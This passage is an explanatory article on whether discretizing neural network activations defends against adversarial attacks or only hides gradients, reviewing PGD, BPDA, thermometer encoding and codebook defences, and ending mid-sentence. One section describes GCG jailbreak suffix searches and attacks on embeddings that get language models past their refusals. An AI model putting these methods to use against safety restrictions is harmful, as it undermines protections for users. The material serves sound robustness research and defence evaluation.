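# Do Discretized Activations Resist Adversarial Attacks on a Model's Internals, or Only Obscure Them?

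## What it means to discretize a model's activations and to attack them

A discretized activation is a value inside a neural network, or at its input, that a rounding or lookup step restricts to a finite set. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed such steps as a defence against adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input so that the network gives a wrong or forbidden output. They hope that rounding removes these changes. Critics reply that rounding mostly disables the gradient, the mathematical tool that most attacks depend on, and that an attacker who works around this can still succeed. Others hold that rounding does protect the network if values lie far enough from the points where the rounded result switches and the layers before the rounding step are stable.

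### Activations, gradients and perturbations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The results are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. For an image, the first layer's input is a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

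Training uses a measure of error, called the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. The gradient gives, for each number that someone could adjust, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation computes these rates, or slopes, by working from the output back to the input and multiplying the slopes of the layers along the way. A trainer uses the gradient for the weights to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient for the pixels to change the input so that the loss rises.

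*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance, but that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true one. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, and the largest perturbation a test allows is the perturbation budget, written ε. A common measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change to any single number in the image. On CIFAR-10, a common budget under this measure is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image.

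Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. *Thermometer Encoding* (2017), a workshop paper by Buckman, Roy and colleagues, repeats an argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2014. If a model adds up 3,072 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, then shifting every pixel by 0.031 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by about 95. Trained networks behave roughly linearly, so small changes accumulate in them too.

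How an attacker finds the right pushes depends on their access to the model. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge who may still send queries and read the answers. A black-box attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls this property transferability. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

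The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where xₜ is the current image, ∇L(xₜ) the gradient of the loss for its pixels, α the step size and Π the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. (The method climbs the loss. The name comes from describing the same thing as descent on the negative loss.) Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.031, the step is 0.010 and the slope stays positive. The pixel goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth step would take it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. All 3,072 numbers move at once in this way, each by its own sign. A single step as large as the whole budget is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient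 sign method.

PGD can get stuck, so attackers run it again from random starting points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the current images at every step and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Testers report an attack's outcome as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly, or as attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

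The conjecture about PGD rests on experiments with networks whose gradients carry useful information. A rounding step takes that information away.

### Forms of discretization

The simplest form of discretization rounds a pixel to fewer levels. For example, a quantizer can divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals, called cells, and replace each value with the midpoint of its cell, so that 0.33 becomes 0.35. The distance from a value to the nearest edge of its cell is the margin, here 0.03. Rounding erases a perturbation that stays inside the cell, so raising the pixel from 0.33 to 0.36 leaves the output at 0.35. But it can enlarge a perturbation that crosses an edge. If an attacker lowers the pixel by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, to 0.299, the output falls to 0.25, a change about three times as large as the attacker's.

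A quantizer can also replace the number with a string of bits. A one-hot code has a single 1, which marks the interval the number falls in. A thermometer code has a 1 for every threshold the number exceeds. In the ten-level version that Athalye and colleagues give, bit k is 1 if the number exceeds k/10.

| Pixel | Rounded | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.299 | 0.25 | 0010000000 | 1100000000 |
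| 0.33 | 0.35 | 0001000000 | 1110000000 |
| 0.36 | 0.35 | 0001000000 | 1110000000 |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 |

Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two places, however far apart the pixel values are. Thermometer codes preserve distance, so 0.33 and 0.299 differ in one bit, while 0.33 and 0.92 differ in six. (*Thermometer Encoding* fills the string from the other end, which carries the same information.) Each bit has its own weights in the first layer, so the network can respond to dark and bright pixels in unrelated ways. With 256 levels, the code loses nothing from an ordinary digital image, so *Thermometer Encoding* does not rely on rounding alone. It also aims to stop the effects of small input changes from adding up linearly. Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence within months.

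Binary networks discretize the activations of their hidden layers. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025) describes a binary neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With inputs 1, 0, 1 and weights 0.6, −0.4, −0.2, the sum is 0.4, so a neuron with a threshold of zero outputs 1. An attacker has to lower the sum by at least 0.4 to change the output that later layers receive.

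A spiking neuron produces its output over a series of time steps. It keeps a running total, the membrane potential, which decays a little at each step and grows with new input. When the total passes the firing threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a 1, and subtracts the threshold from the total at the next step, after the decay. With a threshold of 1, a constant input of 0.6 and a decay that keeps 90% of the total per step, the potential is 0.6 at first (no spike), then 1.14 (spike), 0.63 (no spike) and 1.16 (spike). The next layer receives only 0, 1, 0, 1.

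Vector quantization replaces a whole list of numbers at once. In the form that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), the network learns a codebook, a list of allowed vectors or codes, and swaps each activation vector for the nearest one:

q(z) = eₖ, where k is the index that minimizes ‖z − eₖ‖

With the three codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1, 0). The vector's cell is the region of the plane closer to (1, 0) than to the other codes. Its margin is 0.3, the distance from the vector to the line halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 0).

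Such a codebook can be a severe bottleneck, a layer that all information must pass through and that restricts what can pass. Van den Oord's group turned a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels into a grid of 32 × 32 codes from a list of 512, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. Image tokenizers now work the same way. As *LGQ* (2026) describes them, an encoder network turns the image into vectors, the quantizer turns the vectors into index numbers, and a generative model can then handle the image as a short sequence of symbols, much as it handles text. In codebook collapse, the encoder uses only a fraction of the codes, so the representation is coarser than the length of the list suggests. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) calls this a longstanding problem that is worse for large codebooks.

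A codebook can also be deep inside a network. *Transformer-VQ* (Lingle, 2023) uses one to speed up a language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each position in a text to earlier ones, and was not intended to improve security. Compressing a model's weights to save memory is also often called quantization, but it is a separate practice and can leave the activations continuous.

### How anyone trains a network with steps in it

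The graph of the rounded pixel against the original is a staircase. Its slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps between steps. Because the jumps are isolated points, the slope is called "zero almost everywhere". Backpropagation multiplies slopes, so a single zero factor makes the gradient zero for every layer before the quantizer, and those layers cannot learn. PGD fails for the same reason. It moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixels stay where they started.

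Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave the usual remedy its name, the straight-through estimator. The network runs the quantizer as it is on the way forward, and on the way back the trainer pretends that the quantizer was the identity, a function with slope 1. The idea is older than the name. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) traces it to Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. In code it is one line:

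output = z + sg[ q(z) − z ]

Here sg, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. In the forward pass, z cancels, leaving q(z). In the backward pass, the bracketed term has derivative 0 and z has derivative 1.

The estimated gradient is wrong at any given point, but it helps because it can correctly predict the effect of a longer step. Suppose an activation of 0.33 rounds to 0.35, and the loss would fall if the rounded value were higher. The true slope at 0.33 is zero, since a tiny increase doesn't change the output. The straight-through slope still favours an increase. After several updates the activation passes 0.40, the output jumps to 0.45 and the loss falls. For binary neurons with random noise, Walker and colleagues describe the straight-through estimator as a linear approximation to the difference between the loss with the neuron on and the loss with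 it off, which is the quantity needed for training. The approximation degrades in deep networks, where errors compound from layer to layer. Researchers are still looking for better substitutes. *DiVeQ* (2025) describes several for codebooks, including the rotation trick, which carries the gradient back through a rotation and rescaling that links the vector to its code.

An attacker who has the weights can also replace the quantizer with the stand-in used in training, or with any other smooth one, when computing gradients with respect to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

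### Text, jailbreaks and the places where an attacker can enter

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is therefore already discrete, and NIST names this as a main difficulty in attacking text, since an attacker can't add a small number such as 0.031 to a word. The attack of most concern here is the jailbreak, which NIST defines as a prompt-based attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusals of dangerous requests.

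*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box search for a string of tokens that makes a chosen reply more likely when added to the prompt. In each of many rounds, GCG uses gradients to pick promising token replacements, tests them on the model and keeps what works. It remains a baseline, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) starts from it to study where in the prompt the string should go. GCG shows that gradients can guide an attack even when the input is discrete.

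The model's embedding layer looks up a continuous vector, called an embedding, for each discrete token, and everything after that is continuous unless a designer adds a quantizer. An attacker may therefore intervene at several points in the model. The ordinary user of a hosted chatbot controls the text and perhaps an image, which is a continuous input with thousands of adjustable numbers. Other attackers can supply embeddings directly. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) points to retrieval systems that insert encoded documents into the model without passing through tokens, and to multimodal models that insert encoded images. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can also alter the hidden activations at any layer.

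An attacker has far more options when changing an embedding than when changing a token. One choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens carries about 16 bits, while one embedding of 512 numbers at 16 bits each carries 8,192 bits, though the model may not use all of them. The quantizer's position also matters, because rounding can only affect changes made before it.

### Resisting and obscuring

An attack on a discretized model can fail because no successful attack exists or because the search missed one. Mądry and colleagues combined these possibilities when they described the aim of earlier work on defences as a model that has no adversarial examples, "or at least" none that an attacker can easily find. Evaluating rounding as a defence requires distinguishing the two.

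A cryptographic secret only has to be hard to find, because that difficulty is supposed to hold against every practical method. If a defence stops PGD, we know only that it resists that one method. Athalye and colleagues add that slowing an attack down doesn't protect a model either, so a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second.

Measured robust accuracy has the same weakness. It counts the inputs on which a particular attack failed, so it is only an upper bound on the number for which no successful attack exists. If PGD fools the model on 20 of 100 images and an adaptive attack with the same budget fools it on 90, robust accuracy is at most 10%, not 80%, and a better attack may lower that bound further.

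For a given model, quantizer, distance measure, budget ε and point of entry, the defence resists attacks if few altered versions of the inputs within the budget make the model fail, so that most inputs have none. It only obscures attacks if such versions exist but the usual tools do not find them.

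## The case that discretization protects

Those who expect discretization to resist attacks argue that a quantizer removes small changes, keeps many small changes from adding up, and leaves the attacker with fewer distinct inputs to try. If they are right, even a perfect search would find few inputs that make the network fail.

### Absorption

The idea that a classifier should ignore small enough changes is older than the rounding defences. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an ordinary digital image stores each pixel with 8 bits and discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two images differently when their pixels differ by less than that. A coarser quantizer extends this principle to larger differences and enforces it by discarding finer detail.

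Suppose a model assigns an input to class A if a single value x is below 0.52, and to class B otherwise. x is 0.50, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.03. Without rounding, the attacker raises x to 0.53 and the class changes to B. A quantizer with levels at 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 rounds every value between 0.375 and 0.625 to 0.50, so 0.53 becomes 0.50 again and the class remains A. The attacker would have to raise x by 0.125, about four times the allowed change.

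The quantizer also moves the point where the class changes, from 0.52 to 0.625. An input at 0.61, which used to be well inside class B, now rounds to 0.50 and falls in class A. Increasing it by 0.03 returns it to class B, because 0.64 rounds to 0.75. In this example, rounding helps only if fewer real inputs lie close to 0.625 than close to 0.52.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, turned absorption into a bound for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. With the same quantizer q applied to clean and attacked observations, the bound is

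largest loss of expected reward ≤ ζ · max ‖q(s) − q(ŝ)‖

where s is the true observation, ŝ is any altered version within the budget and ζ is a constant. It holds if the agent's actions change at most in proportion to its input. When every altered version of s stays in the same cell as s, the distance on the right is zero. But the maximum runs over all observations, so one that lies near an edge is enough to make the bound positive.

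The quantizer gives each number in the observation its own codebook, usually with 4 to 16 levels learned during training to fit the values that occur. The tests covered five simulated control tasks, mostly robots. The attacker altered the observations at every time step, using either random noise or ten steps of PGD. The score is the average reward across a range of attack strengths, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. For a two-legged walking robot, quantization raised the score averaged over all attacks from 55.7 to 68.4, and over the five tasks the gain was about 11 points. Evenly spaced levels gave a little over half of that gain. In the Atari game Freeway, an attack with a budget of 3/255 cut an ordinary agent's reward from 33.9 to zero, while the quantized agent still earned 32.9. In Pong, the quantized agent lost almost every point at 10/255.

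Luu and colleagues treat the quantizer as the identity during training, but they do not say whether they also did so when computing the PGD attacks. They also consider such transformations advantageous because attackers cannot differentiate them, but critics blame this property for misleading results. Their random-noise results avoid this problem because noise needs no gradient. Under noise, the quantizer raised the walking robot's score from 84.4 to 88.9 and a four-legged robot's from 71.5 to 78.5. The quantizer therefore seems to absorb perturbations here. Under one of the PGD attacks, though, the walking robot's score rose far more, from 42.1 to 65.4, and hidden gradients could account for part of that gain. The settings are also simple, since the robots' observations are short lists of numbers and the two games have plain, flat-coloured graphics.

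In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) reduced each colour value in the images from 256 levels to 4 evenly spaced ones (2 bits) and trained networks on the result without adversarial training. They attacked the networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), using budgets of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of images that their full-precision networks classified correctly.

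| Images | No attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 levels | 86.5 | 61.1 | 55.2 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 levels | 82.0 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, 256 levels | 98.2 | 75.9 | 38.5 | 26.4 |
| MNIST, 4 levels | 97.8 | 97.4 | 35.4 | 35.3 |

With 4 levels, doubling the CIFAR-10 budget from 8/255 to 16/255 makes no difference, and doubling it again halves the accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Panda and colleagues added the perturbation to images they had already rounded, and then rounded again. Rounding puts every value at the midpoint of its cell, 0.125 from the nearest edge. A budget of 8/255 or 16/255 could then never move a value across an edge, while 32/255, which is 0.1255, just could. On MNIST, 0.1 would be too small, and 0.2 and 0.3 would have the same effect because each is enough to cross exactly one edge. Only the loss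 of about three points at the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets would remain unexplained. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows absorption under the best possible conditions, because an attacker who alters the image before it is first rounded would find pixels at every distance from an edge.

The study does not state how the attack's gradient passed through the rounding step. MNIST is an easy case for any such defence, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and rounding removes little that matters. But the effect also appeared on harder data. At 16/255, 4-level networks lost only 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 2.8 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where an answer counted as correct if the network's top five included the true class. Panda and colleagues concede that networks need adversarial training to withstand multi-step attacks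 and larger budgets.

### Non-linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because small changes add up in networks that behave almost linearly. They thought near-linear networks were easier to train, but strongly non-linear ones were better at resisting attack.

The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Menet, Gagnon and colleagues (2018) observe in *Spartan Networks* that an active ReLU passes on a change in full, so a well-aimed change can grow from layer to layer. A step function passes on no change until its input crosses a threshold. Panda and colleagues add that a near-linear network extends its behaviour from the training data into regions that the data doesn't cover, and that adversarial inputs lie in those regions. An attacker who follows the gradient also extrapolates, using the slope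 at one point to predict the effect of a larger change. A step function's slope is zero between thresholds, so it can't predict the effect of crossing one.

However, rounded values can still track the original values on average. For example, suppose a neuron sums 1,000 pixels with weights of +1 or −1, and the pixel values are spread evenly over rounding cells 0.25 wide. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the sum. Ignoring the ends of the range, this pushes 12% of the pixels into a neighboring cell, and the rounded value of each of those 120 pixels changes by 0.25. The sum rises by 30, the same as without rounding. Rounding reduces the attack's total effect only if the data lie away from the cell edges, or if later layers respond differently to a few large changes than to many small ones. Thermometer encoding makes such a non-linear response possible.

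Other researchers dispute the premise. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes in its review of explanations that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) attributes adversarial examples to a decision boundary that lies close to the data, regardless of the number of dimensions. On that view, a step function helps only if it moves the boundary away from the data, and the input at 0.61 above shows that it can move the boundary closer.

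Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether discretizing activations inside the network stops perturbations from growing. They replaced ReLU with a function that squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1 and then rounds it. With 2 bits, the allowed values are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. The thresholds are evenly spaced in the fixed version, while the dynamic version learns them along with the weights. Both versions and the ReLU baseline received adversarial training.

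On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and seven steps of PGD, the ReLU network classified 48.7% of images correctly. Fixed thresholds raised this to 63.2% with 3 bits, 70.5% with 2 bits and 72.4% with 1 bit, so accuracy rose as the steps got coarser, as expected from the argument. The best dynamic version, with 2 bits, reached 79.8%. On clean images, it scored 85.8%, slightly below ReLU's 87.6%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD rose from 94.0% to between 98.4% and 98.8%.

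A network with steps in it needs some stand-in gradient to train at all, but Rakin and colleagues do not say whether their attacks used one. Their other tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that PGD was missing many successful attacks. This table gives the accuracy of the dynamic version, in per cent:

| Attack | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| PGD | 77.6 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
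| FGSM | 76.1 | 76.4 | 74.5 |
| Transfer from an unquantized network | 49.2 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD, although PGD takes several steps and should find better perturbations. Adversarial images that fooled VGG16, an ordinary image network trained for the same task, reduced accuracy far more than either. An attacker with full access to the quantized network could also use those images, so if the perturbation budget was the same, the network's accuracy against that attacker is at most the figure in the last row. The study does not state the budget for the transfer attack.

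Rakin and colleagues also tried ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates slopes by querying the model with slightly different inputs. It succeeded on 82% of images against the ReLU network and on none against the quantized ones. They explain that the quantizer kept ZOO from approximating the gradient, which leaves open whether adversarial images existed. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, did find them for quantized networks without adversarial training, eventually succeeding on every image. But the average size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, rose from 0.12 without coarse rounding to 0.55 with 1 bit. If the attack found the smallest changes available, this supports the more modest claim that quantization makes the attacker use larger ones.

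### Capacity

The capacity argument starts with the number of inputs available to an attacker. Menet and colleagues compare an MNIST image, which takes 6,272 bits to store, with its label, which takes 4. Training examples cover almost none of the possible images, and an attacker can look for errors in all the rest. Quantizing removes most of these possibilities. A ReLU output stored with 32 bits has about 2 billion possible values, while a step function has two. In their test, a network that begins with such steps was about 20 points more accurate than an ordinary one on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. They built the attack on a substitute model, so no gradient went through the steps.

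The contrast is greater for larger models. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, a plausible size for one activation in a language model, can carry 65,536 bits, while a single code from a codebook of 16,000 entries carries about 14. For similar reasons, designers have added codebooks to vision models, and have added sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, to language models.

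However, models rarely pass on just one code. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) quantizes 576 patches of each image separately, and with 14 bits per code, these carry about 8,000 bits in total. The GCG search has jailbroken models with suffixes of 20 tokens, which carry only about 300 bits when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

The two totals are not quite comparable, because an attacker can choose any token for a suffix, while a small change to an image may reach only the codes nearest to the original. This limit is central to Luu and colleagues' version of the argument, in which protection depends on how many codes lie within the perturbation budget, and a smaller codebook leaves fewer. But if the attacker can switch each of the 576 patches between its original code and just one neighbour, that still leaves 576 bits of choice. A count of bits therefore cannot establish that no harmful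 combination remains, because that depends on what the combinations do to the rest of the model.

A more refined version of the argument concerns which information gets through. In the information bottleneck method, a trainer looks for an internal representation Z that maximizes

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where X is the input, Y is the correct answer and β sets the strength of the compression. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The representation should keep what helps to predict the answer and drop the rest, which ideally includes the attacker's changes.

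Garuso (2026) combined this method with codebooks in a master's thesis at Rowan University, *Adversarial Robustness in Signal Classification Through Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck*. She tested it on MNIST and on radio signals, where the task is to recognize the modulation, which is how a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave. According to the abstract, discrete bottlenecks beat both ordinary classifiers and continuous bottlenecks under several white-box attacks, including adaptive ones. The abstract gives no figures, and the university has embargoed the full text until July 2027.

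*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) compresses each radio signal from 65,536 bits to 448, using 64 codes from a codebook of 128. One of its two defences puts the codebook inside the classifier. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, this classifier was right on about 90% of signals, compared with 33% for the same design without a codebook. On clean signals, accuracy was 99.5% with the codebook and 100% without it. The attack targeted the quantized classifier itself, but the paper does not state what gradient the attack used for the quantizer. Training used a smooth random approximation to the choice of code.

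Their other defence leaves the classifier unchanged and first passes the signal through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Accuracy under PGD stayed above 95% with a codebook in the autoencoder, but was only 54% with a continuous autoencoder. The attack seems to have used only the classifier's gradient, as it did in *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda, 2025), which first tested the idea. This makes the test a weak measure of security, because the attacker in effect did not know that the autoencoder was there. But if the attack used no gradient from either autoencoder, the discrete one did better because it removed more of these particular perturbations, not because it hid gradients.

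Discretization protected the classifier without completely absorbing the attacks. Garuso and colleagues found that attacks changed the codes and in some cases introduced codes absent from the clean signal. The classifier still recognized signals well for the modulation type with the highest share of new codes. The task is also easy, with six classes of synthetic, almost noise-free signals that an undefended classifier identifies perfectly.

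Speech recognition offers a more direct test of capacity. Neural audio codecs compress speech with a series of codebooks, each of which encodes what the previous ones left over, so using more codebooks lets more information through. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) varied the number of codebooks and measured a speech recognizer's word error rate. They first ran PGD on the recognizer alone. With a small perturbation budget, the attack raised the error rate of Whisper, a widely used recognizer, to 38%, and passing the audio through a codec lowered it to between 9% and 11%. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best, since few codebooks damaged the speech and many preserved the perturbation. *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, an earlier abstract of this work, described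 that middle range as a balance between these two effects.

The balance largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues gave the attacker a gradient through the codebooks. To compute the attack, they replaced each choice of the nearest code with a weighted average of nearby codes, then tested the attack on the unmodified codec. Error rates rose substantially for codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks. With some exceptions, adding codebooks now lowered the error rate or left it about the same, whereas it should rise if the capacity argument is right.

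## The case that discretization only hides the gradient

The audio codecs that Prescott and colleagues tested looked protective until the attacker had a gradient through the codebooks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had argued more generally in 2018 that when a step such as rounding makes a gradient-based attack fail, adversarial examples usually still exist within the budget, but the attack can no longer find them. They examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven depended on broken gradients, and the researchers found adversarial examples that defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

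### Types of obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is an older, broader term that covers any model whose gradients are useless for building adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an early case involving defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the model's gradients around the training points. FGSM failed when the attacker used the distilled model's own gradients, even though the model still had adversarial examples. The attacker found them by training an ordinary substitute model on the distilled model's answers and using FGSM on the substitute to build images that also fooled the distilled model.

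Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguish three types:

- A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no usable slope, and sometimes because of numerical instability.
- A stochastic gradient comes from randomness at test time. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next.
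- An exploding or vanishing gradient comes from very deep computation, for example when a defence repeatedly feeds a network its own output. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all these passes, and the product can become enormous or almost zero.

Discretization produces shattered gradients, which differ from vanishing gradients. A vanishing gradient is a product of many small factors, and rewriting the calculation can recover it. A quantizer's slope is exactly zero, and this single factor makes the whole product zero, so rewriting the other layers cannot recover the lost information.

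Each type has its own countermeasure. The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. For very deep computation, the attacker searches over a different set of variables to avoid the long chain. The attacker uses BPDA for shattered gradients.

### How BPDA gets past a quantizer

BPDA changes one part of an ordinary gradient attack:

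1. Run the model forward on the current input, with the real quantizer in place, and compute the loss.
2. Work backward from the loss as usual, but at the quantizer use the slope of a smooth stand-in. The simplest choice is the straight-through estimator, with slope 1.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that this gradient gives, and return it to the budget if it has left.
4. Repeat, testing each new input on the real model.

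Suppose a quantizer rounds an input x to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The model turns the rounded value q into the score 4(q − 0.62) and answers A if the score is negative and B if it is positive. An input of x = 0.60 rounds to 0.50, so the score is −0.48 and the answer is A. The true gradient of the score with respect to x is 0. The straight-through gradient is 4, because the score rises by 4 for each unit of q and the attacker treats q as if it were x.

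| Step | x | Rounded value | Score | True gradient | Straight-through gradient | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0 | 4 | B |

The attacker's first two steps don't change the answer. The third moves x across the cell edge at 0.625, and the answer changes after a total movement of 0.03, within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. The gradient of 4 was wrong at every point in the table, but the staircase rises by 0.25 for every 0.25 of x, so its average slope over longer distances is 1.

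The example also shows why the forward pass needs the real quantizer. Without rounding, the answer would change just above 0.62, and an attacker searching that smooth model might stop at 0.621, where the real model still answers A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is only approximate. Their attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, while defenders often tested with seven.

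If x starts at 0.55, the straight-through gradient is still 4, but the budget ends at 0.581, short of the edge. The attack fails because no input within the budget changes the answer, so the quantizer does protect this input. A tester can check this by hand when the input is one number, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and far too many combinations to check, so the tester sees only that the attack failed.

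Quantizing the hidden layers has a further weakness that quantizing the pixels lacks. Training the model already requires a stand-in gradient for the hidden quantizers, so an attacker with the weights can use the same one to compute gradients back to the pixels. The defender can't remove the stand-in without giving up the training method.

A gradient that is accurate enough for training may still be too inaccurate for an attack. In training, errors partly cancel over thousands of images and updates, but an attack on one image can average only over its own steps. Walker and colleagues also found that the straight-through approximation gets worse in deep networks. A test should begin with an attack that uses this approximation, but that attack's failure alone is little evidence that the model is robust.

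Some defenders reply that the stand-in can be made useless. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, point out that the identity is a good stand-in only if preprocessing returns something close to its input. They combined lossy compression with random distortions so that the output differs greatly from the input and varies between runs. They report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with averaging over the randomness.

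But the general form of BPDA can use any smooth approximation of the discretization step, and thermometer encoding already turns a number into a string of bits that looks nothing like the number. The 7% figure holds for the attacks that Qiu and colleagues ran, and they invite others to design adaptive ones. Much of their argument also depends on randomness, which an ordinary quantizer lacks.

### Thermometer encoding

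Thermometer encoding is the best-documented case because its designers took the missing gradient seriously. *Thermometer Encoding* describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that encodes each pixel with 16 levels. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, the network classified 79.2% of images correctly under its designers' strongest white-box attack. The best earlier result, from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, was 50.0%. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 89.9% compared with 87.3%.

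Ordinary PGD cannot work through the encoding, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack for it called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For every pixel, the attack lists the intervals that the budget allows and gives each an adjustable score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and feeds the network the weighted mixture of the corresponding codes. For example, a mixture of 70% of 1110000000 and 30% of 1111000000 is 1, 1, 1, 0.3 and then zeros. The mixture varies smoothly with the scores, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, and the attack follows that gradient to increase the loss. After the last step, the attack assigns each pixel the interval with the highest score. Buckman and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, both to test the network and to produce the attacked images for its training.

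Athalye and colleagues saw a problem in the designers' own results. Adversarial images built for an adversarially trained network without thermometer encoding reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the network, should have done at least as well, but it left accuracy near 80%.

They then applied BPDA, with a stand-in for each bit. For bit k of an l-level code and a pixel x, the stand-in is

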